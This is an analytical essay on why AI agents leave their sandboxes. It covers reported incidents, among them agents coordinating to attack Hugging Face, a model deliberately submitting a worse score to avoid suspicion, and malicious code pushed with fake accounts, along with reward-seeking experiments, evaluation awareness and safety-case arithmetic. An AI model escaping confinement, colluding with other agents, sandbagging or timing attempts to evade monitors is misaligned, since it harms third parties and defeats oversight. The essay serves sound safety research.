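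Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so the agents could learn what the scorer did next only if one of them submitted and left behind a program that reported to the rest. Other agents tried to bring down the programs they had to attack, knowing that they would almost certainly fail their own task if the experiment went wrong. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Its choice was only partly generous, because it had already seen the flag in a forbidden way and expected the scorer to fail it.

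The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part. A few refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that described the attack as "clearly unethical". These refusals count against the claim that any intelligent system will resist confinement, since the agents that refused ran on the same models as those that attacked. They knew of a way out that others were using and did not take it, though some may have objected only to the attack and not to the messages or the internet access.

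Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, holds that models seek freedom because it serves their goals. METR's findings are compatible with this, because access to Hugging Face was a means to a pass. What remains open is how general the search for freedom is. If agents have learned that access is useful for almost anything, they should want it before they know what they will use it for. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample did show a broader interest in infrastructure or login details, and many had no clear idea of how the attack would help, only a hope of finding something useful. But the agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to its task. (Its run ended shortly afterwards, so it may simply have used up its budget.)

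### How far the environment was to blame

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never fully sealed, because it was connected to a software service. High-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which she used to audit, often have no internet connection. She is right about the sandbox, and the connection explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried.

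The tasks explain part of that. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the benchmark, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

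OpenAI blamed four faults in the models' behaviour as well as the environment: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. For example, one agent held back because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation.

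The company also admitted running the agents without many of the safeguards that surround its public models. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Putting ChatGPT's usual software and instructions around the model could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100 without retraining. This suggests that these models' tendency to break out of a sandbox depends heavily on the software and instructions around them.

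The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it had shut down another internal system that had escaped its sandbox. According to Booth, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. The email showed that the model had got out, but we can't determine from the email alone what the model was trying to do.

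The motive is clearer in a case that *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites from Anthropic's documentation of Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was aiming for a score that would survive inspection, and unlike most of the July agents, it took into account that people might look.

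The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents have also escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. It adds that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR has called on companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and how those motives arose. The UK's AI Security Institute had given its agents the internet access that some of them misused, so it had good reason to respond by changing its tests. Poor confinement largely explains that case, but it can't explain why a model would disguise its own score.

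### A sandbox weakened on purpose

Incidents are a poor guide to how often a model would leave, because nobody counts the times a model had the chance and ignored it. Anthropic measured this more systematically by putting models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Because the sandbox was weak, a low count means that the models left the opening alone or didn't notice it, rather than that they couldn't get out.

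The security news site Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The difference between the last two is too small to matter, and establishing it reliably would take over 100,000 scenarios per model. The fall from 39 per cent is large, perhaps because Anthropic trained its newer models to respect the limits of a sandbox. The newer models may also be better at judging what their instructions permit, or more willing to stop when they get stuck.

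A less welcome possible explanation is that the newer models recognised the test. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are evidence against a simple link between capability and escape, because Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software and yet escaped far less often.

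Three per cent is still a lot for systems that run in large numbers. If 1,200 agents each had a 3.1 per cent chance of using an outside credential, about 37 would do so. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

### Models that follow their grader

METR inferred motives mainly from what agents wrote while reasoning. This can mislead, because a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what a model believed and checked whether its behaviour changed.

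The researchers wanted to measure reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to test them on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend.

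Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; the other set reverses these preferences. They used training rather than a prompt because a model might treat the information in a prompt as false, or treat it as a test and give the answer the tester seems to want. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

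The experiment tested OpenAI's o3 model at an early and a late stage of a single training run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

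The late model broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so documents describing the grader as rewarding completion made little difference. When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, the model kept its promise.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether later models simply learn more from documents of any kind. They wrote documents about preferences in coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, and varied who held them. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later models sided more and more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents gave opposing preferences to two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little from earlier to later models. In a separate experiment, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained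 to cheat on tests.

These results come from models without the safety training that developers normally add, and the effect may not be general. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward). The effect did not appear. One project on one model can't overturn the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model follow its grader.

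None of these experiments offered a model a way out of a box, but they bear on confinement because a reward-seeker stays or leaves according to what it thinks the grader rewards. It has a reason to stay if it thinks it would lose the reward by leaving, and a reason to leave if it thinks the grader judges only results and it can get better ones outside. Højmark and colleagues add that in the extreme case it might try to take control of the grading itself. If it believes there is no grader, its operators can predict very little about what it will do from knowing that it seeks reward.

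A model might also please its grader only to protect some other goal, for example because it expects developers to modify it if it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, and their test can't distinguish it from valuing the grader's approval for its own sake. So a large gap between the two copies doesn't rule out that the model seeks good scores to preserve its ability to pursue other goals.

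### Why such traits spread in training

The agents had developed these habits before the July evaluation. OpenAI traced the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model, agents communicated without authorisation more often. They also probed the surrounding system more often, for instance by searching for hidden files or grading code. OpenAI thinks the communication started because it also trains agents to work in teams, and some carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

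*Beam Model Technical Report*, which documents another developer's model, offers a simple account of how a habit like this can grow. After each batch of training attempts, the weight that the model gives to a behaviour changes according to

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

In this formula from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), $\theta$ is the logarithm of the weight and $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour. The advantage, $\bar{A}$, is how much better those attempts score, on average, than other attempts at the same task. The constant $\kappa\eta$ depends on the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of attempts with an advantage of 2 grows as fast as one that appears in 10 per cent with an advantage of 0.2. A behaviour that never appears can't grow, however well it would score. The developers borrowed the idea from population genetics, and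 found they could predict changes during training better when they combined how common a behaviour was at the start with its advantage.

On this account, an agent can learn to leave its sandbox without any prior wish to do so, if it tries to access something outside in a few training attempts and those attempts score better than the rest.

The formula also helps to explain why training might favour a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose training is split equally among ten environments, and in each one 10 per cent of attempts use a trick that works only there. Each trick then appears in 1 per cent of all attempts. If the model also reasons about the grader in 1 per cent of attempts in every environment, and this earns as much reward as the tricks, the reasoning grows at the same rate as each trick. With 100 environments, each trick appears in only 0.1 per cent of all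 attempts, while reasoning about the grader still appears in 1 per cent and grows ten times as fast.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. If reasoning about the grader is rarer at the start, training must be more varied before that reasoning prevails, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Similarly, in the example above, if only one attempt in 1,000 initially includes reasoning about the grader, the break-even point moves from 10 environments to 100.

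In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research made such arguments more formal. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on several training set-ups. Like the earlier arguments, the paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is awkward for developers, because varied training also makes a model useful for many tasks.

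Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers whether training would go further and produce a schemer, a system that seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal of its own. Unlike a system that simply seeks reward, a schemer must also work out when to stop because reward no longer serves its goal. If training never uses this extra reasoning, the system may lose it and simply seek reward. This argument makes a reward-seeker the more likely result, but it depends on the reasoning going unused. A system that often checks whether reward still serves its goal would be using the reasoning, and so would keep it.

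### Three explanations compared

A system might leave confinement because it is driven to keep its options open, as it would be under a causal entropic force. It might reason that getting out would help it achieve some goal. Or training might have made it so persistent in pursuing a task or a score that it tries everything it can, including leaving. The last two explanations overlap, since a persistent agent also has to reason about means. But an agent that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of leaving should stop trying when it no longer looks worthwhile, while a merely persistent one may carry on.

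| Situation | Drive for open options | Instrumental reasoning | Persistence at a task or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, but with no task | Leaves if it sees more options outside | Leaves only if it has a lasting goal that the outside would serve | Stays |
| Can finish its task inside | Leaves, or puts off finishing | Finishes and stays, unless it gains from extra certainty or from being out of reach | Finishes and stays |
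| Can't finish its task inside | Leaves | Leaves if the likely gain is worth the cost | Leaves, and may go on when there is little to gain |
| Can help other agents by ending its own run | Refuses | Accepts if this serves its goal | Accepts only if its own task is already lost |

The July incident can't test the predictions for an idle system, because every agent in the evaluation had a task. Idleness is also a slightly odd condition for a language model, which computes nothing until a program gives it input. A fair test would keep an agent running without an assignment, with an exit it knows about and can use. No laboratory seems to have published such a test.

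OpenAI's count of unsolved tasks comes closer to testing what happens when a system can do its work without leaving confinement. If agents leave because of instrumental reasoning or persistence, those with hopeless tasks should look for help elsewhere most often. A drive to keep options open gives no reason to expect this, because the outside offers the same options whatever the task is. However, OpenAI didn't set this up as an experiment. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops running, so agents with easy tasks had less time to find the message board, which may account for some of the 47-fold difference. The remaining 7 per cent of tasks also aren't clear evidence that agents left without needing to, because one agent can fail at a task that another has solved.

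The agents that finished are also evidence against the entropic account, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run and all its options. A system that wanted to keep its options open would have put off submitting for as long as it could, and it would certainly not have volunteered for an experiment that might end its run. A defender of the account could reply that these agents were maximising the whole group's options. That would fit the sacrifices, but it changes what counts as an option to suit the case, which Marcus and Davis objected to in the theory from the beginning.

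Instrumental reasoning and persistence are harder to separate, and both probably played a part. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and that many kept working on Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. This could be blind persistence, but continuing also made some sense given the agents' belief that the flag wasn't enough. METR observed that many agents couldn't say how the attack would help them, which fits persistence better. But some agents ran experiments to find out how the scorer worked, which looks more like instrumental reasoning.

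Researchers could take this further with the method of Højmark and colleagues. They could give two copies of a model the same impossible task and the same open exit, and train one copy on documents describing a grader that fails any agent that leaves. If that copy stayed while the other left, the score would be the likely motive. If both left, the motive might be something else, such as finishing the task regardless of the score. Repeating the comparison with an easy task, and then with no task, would test the drive to keep options open. METR couldn't have run this experiment on the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, but researchers could use other models. A copy that stayed only to protect its score might leave as soon as it believed that nobody was scoring it, so operators would also learn when to worry.

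## How far a safety argument can rest on motives

An operator who wants to show that a system will stay in its box can argue that it won't try to leave, or that it would fail if it tried. For any single run, the two claims fit into one formula:

$$P(\text{escape})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

The attempt rate depends on the AI's motives. Evidence about them comes from what models do when they find an opening, how developers trained them, and theories about which goals make leaving worthwhile. The success rate depends on the barriers, which can be assessed through proofs, attacks by testers, and trials of monitoring software. The AI will not escape if either rate is zero, but for trained systems, only claims about the success rate have ever been backed by a proof.

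One AISI experiment gives rough figures for how often a model agrees to attempt an escape and how often it then succeeds undetected. Researchers asked models to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64 per cent of its runs. When it went ahead in the weakest sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Multiplying its 36 per cent compliance rate by 45 per cent gives an undetected escape in about 16 per cent of runs. This is approximate because the compliance rate covers all the sandboxes, not just the weakest. The researchers had also asked the model to escape, so that rate may be very different from how often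 it would try unprompted.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer gives a system 10,000 chances to leave and it never tries. If its true attempt rate is $a$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-a)^{10{,}000}$. At a rate of 3 in 10,000 this comes to about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it is smaller still. The 95 per cent upper bound on the attempt rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. (In general, $n$ clean tests give a bound of about $3/n$.)

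Once the system is in wide use, at a million runs a day, this bound still allows up to 300 attempts a day. If the barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts, and its failures are unrelated to when the system tries, that means up to 0.3 escapes a day, or about two a week.

But a capable system may be able to tell when the barrier is going to fail. This barrier would let the system through in about 1,000 of every million runs. A system that recognised those runs and tried only then would succeed every time, and there could be up to 300 escapes a day. The barrier would be no worse than before, but it would no longer reduce the number of escapes, because the system would never make the attempts that the barrier would have blocked.

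| Clean tests | Attempts per day the tests still allow | Escapes per day if failures are unrelated to attempts | Escapes per day if the system tries only when it would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | up to 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.3 | up to 300 |
| 1 million | 3 | 0.003 | up to 3 |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 0.00003 | up to 0.03 |

To bring the bound below one escape a year, the developer would need about 1.1 million clean tests if failures are unrelated to attempts, and about 1.1 billion if the system times its attempts to coincide with failures.

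A selective system also makes the tests less informative. If the test barrier fails as often as the real one, only about ten of the 10,000 tests contain an opening, so the developer has tested the system's motives only about ten times. A system that used each opening with a probability of 26 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of using none of them. Developers can avoid this by deliberately leaving openings in the tests, as Anthropic did with its weakened sandbox. Conitzer's inner sandbox, which is meant to be broken, would serve the same purpose during real work.

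The averages also don't show how escapes would be distributed. "Fails once in 1,000 attempts" might describe a barrier that fails at random, or one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a flaw that any attempt would find. The expected number of escapes is 0.3 a day in both cases. In the second case, though, there is a 99.9% chance of no escapes and a 0.1% chance of 300 a day until somebody fixes the flaw. Runs can also influence each other, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

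### Which runs count as tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was among transcripts that search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

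Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. But 98 per cent of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and we can't tell whether a model would use a way out from cases where it had none. Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times higher. The same models can look almost perfectly safe or fairly risky, depending on the denominator.

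Both figures leave out attempts that failed or did little damage, so neither is an attempt rate. They also don't apply directly to ordinary use, because in all four incidents the model was working on a hacking exercise, without the usual safeguards, in an environment that one outside partner had built and misconfigured. The transcripts were also reviewed by Claude, and if Claude models shared a tendency to excuse this kind of behaviour, the reviewer might have it too.

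### When the system suspects a test

The calculation with 10,000 tests assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96 per cent of cases, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that wanted to leave and expected to lose its chance if anyone found out would behave well in exactly those cases.

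Suppose the developer's 10,000 tests have the same rate of suspicion, and the developer throws out every run in which the model considered that it might be in a test. That leaves 400 runs, which raises the upper bound on the attempt rate from 3 in 10,000 to about 75 in 10,000. At that rate the model could make 7,500 attempts a day, and 7.5 of them would get through even a barrier whose failures are unrelated to attempts.

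This treats the evidence pessimistically, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. A system with no wish to leave might well notice that a situation looks artificial and carry on with its work. The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything.

The 96 per cent rate in tests also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's tendency to make this distinction and its ability to do so as separate things to measure. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 per cent of its real jobs, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart, and a model that wanted to misbehave only outside tests wouldn't know when to start. But if it suspected a test in only 5 per cent of real jobs, and tests and real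 jobs were equally common, its suspicion would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The rate in real use matters as much as the rate in tests, but it is harder to measure because any run set up to measure it is itself a kind of test.

A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested changes this model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other traps,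 but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw.

The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than escape. But a fivefold difference from one added sentence is large. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without that sentence, in which case the 34 per cent figure could be too low.

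OpenAI likewise accepts that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of one Claude model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

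### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

A model's belief that it is being tested can also lead tests to overstate how often it would attack systems it knew to be real. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes this may attack a real company's server because it thinks the server is part of the exercise.

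AISI had to consider this explanation after its own incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt did no harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that its targets were simulated people, but its stated reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

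The belief that nobody real was involved therefore looks at least partly like an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So if a system suspects it is being tested, an attempt to escape still counts against it, but a clean record is weaker evidence that it is safe.

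### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system stayed in its box because it had no wish to leave or because it recognised the test, so they have turned to interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects this awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. AISI's figure of 96 per cent comes from a different test and uses a looser measure, which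 counted every run in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the choices in those 43 per cent of transcripts were mostly to behave better, the audit makes the model look safer than it is. If awareness mostly led the model to mention that the scenario seemed artificial, the audit may be roughly right.

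Researchers can learn more by changing a model's internal activity than by reading its transcripts. In the system card that Ivanov quotes, Anthropic identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished testing from conversation, and suppressed it. The model then talked less about being tested and misbehaved moderately more often, which suggests that awareness of being tested had been improving its results. However, suppressing one pattern may leave other traces of the same suspicion in place, or disturb something unrelated that also affects behaviour.

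Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a hidden wish to leave, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of such wishes and never raises a false alarm. If the detector finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If it could find only half of such wishes, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Either result would be useful on top of a clean test record, especially if the system couldn't tell that the detector was running. But a developer would have to know the detection rate, and the obvious way to measure it is to train models with known hidden motives and see how many the detector catches. Motives that arise by accident in ordinary training might look different inside the network, so the measured rate might not apply to them.

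The older method of reading a model's written reasoning is losing some of its value. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

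If a model learns to plan without writing, an operator could lose confidence in both factors in the formula, the attempt rate and the success rate, because written reasoning is evidence about motives and monitors also use it to stop attempts. AISI's sandbox experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, even without seeing any reasoning. A stronger sandbox forces a system to do more to get out, which gives a monitor more to notice.

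### Supplement or substitute

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might give for an AI system's safety into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. In a control argument, the developer claims that it couldn't cause one with the existing safeguards around it, and in a trustworthiness argument, that it wouldn't cause one even if it could. The fourth type, deference, is for much more powerful systems and relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

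Inability and control arguments concern how often escape attempts would succeed, while trustworthiness arguments concern how often the AI would make them. Deference arguments shift the question to the advisers' motives. In 2024 many developers could still rely largely on inability, but that is now much harder, at least for escape by hacking, because some models can break into a hardened company network. Safety arguments now have to rest mostly on control and trustworthiness, and people disagree about how much to rely on each.

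Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that containment should only supplement good motives. A barrier might be useful while developers are still working on a system's goals, but unless people intend to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they will eventually have to depend on its motives. He expected the success rate in the formula to approach 1 as systems become more capable, so that only a very low attempt rate could keep the product small. That is plausible for barriers with undiscovered flaws, which includes nearly every barrier in use. But the evidence for a low attempt rate also gets weaker as systems improve, because a more capable system is better at recognising tests.

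Moon and Varshney take the opposite view, that a safety guarantee shouldn't depend on learned behaviour at all. They rank methods by the range of cases each can cover. Empirical methods, in which they include adversarial testing, interpretability and ordinary sandboxing, cover only the cases somebody has tried. Training a model to behave well can at best cover a specified range of inputs. Only a proof about the software around the model covers every action the model could take. They point to "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave under certain conditions. These models kept misbehaving under those conditions after standard safety training because they could distinguish training from real use.

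This seems right as a ranking of guarantees, and it gives an operator a good reason to use a proof wherever one is available. It is less useful for judging how much safety each method provides, since a proof about where an agent can send its reports doesn't make the reports honest. If an AI helps with safety research, escape may be a less serious danger than deliberately bad work, which no barrier prevents.

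An operator can reconcile the two positions by asking, for each kind of harm, what would happen if the system tried to cause it on every run. With the barrier that fails once in 1,000 attempts, a million runs a day would produce 1,000 escapes. The clean record in 10,000 tests brings this down to 0.3 a day, so the argument relies on motives for a reduction of more than 3,000 times. An operator who could tolerate 1,000 escapes a day hardly needs the evidence about motives. But if one escape would be a disaster, almost the whole argument depends on those 10,000 tests, even if the operator claims to have several layers of defence. AISI now applies a strict version of this approach to its own testing, and says that evaluation environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

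### Anthropic's low rating

In practice, developers combine both kinds of argument. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such risk assessments in detail, tentatively agreed. He also wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the company's judgements about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold remain "a function of vibes", meaning that it gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement.

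The June system card for Mythos 5, as corrected by Anthropic (2026), rated the alignment risk as very low. In July, Mythos 5 attacked the software project during AISI's tests. By September, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. It had learned more about what its models would try, though no barrier had weakened in the meantime.

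Mythos 5.2's rating updates an argument made in August in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and the argument's claims correspond closely to the two factors. On success, the *Risk Report* argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that monitoring, sandboxing and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe. On attempts, it argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about does little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does would very probably have been noticed.

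Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining four weaker conclusions. It considers this kind of hidden misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and its review of how it trained these models. Four moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But Anthropic learned about both earlier and current models partly by testing them, so a model's ability to recognise tests could weaken several of the reasons together. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

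In the report, Anthropic is also less confident in its barriers against the worst motives. It considers a catastrophe "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is hidden and affects everything. A system with hidden misalignment could choose when to act on it, so Anthropic is right not to assume the same success rate for every kind of motive.

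The low rating depends heavily on the claim about motives. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 2 per cent chance of hidden misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that the safeguards work. The chance that a model has this kind of misalignment and the safeguards don't prevent a catastrophe is then at most 0.8 per cent. That limit would rise to 1.4 per cent if the safeguards worked only 30 per cent of the time, and to 8 per cent if the chance of hidden misalignment were 20 per cent and the safeguards still worked 60 per cent of the time.
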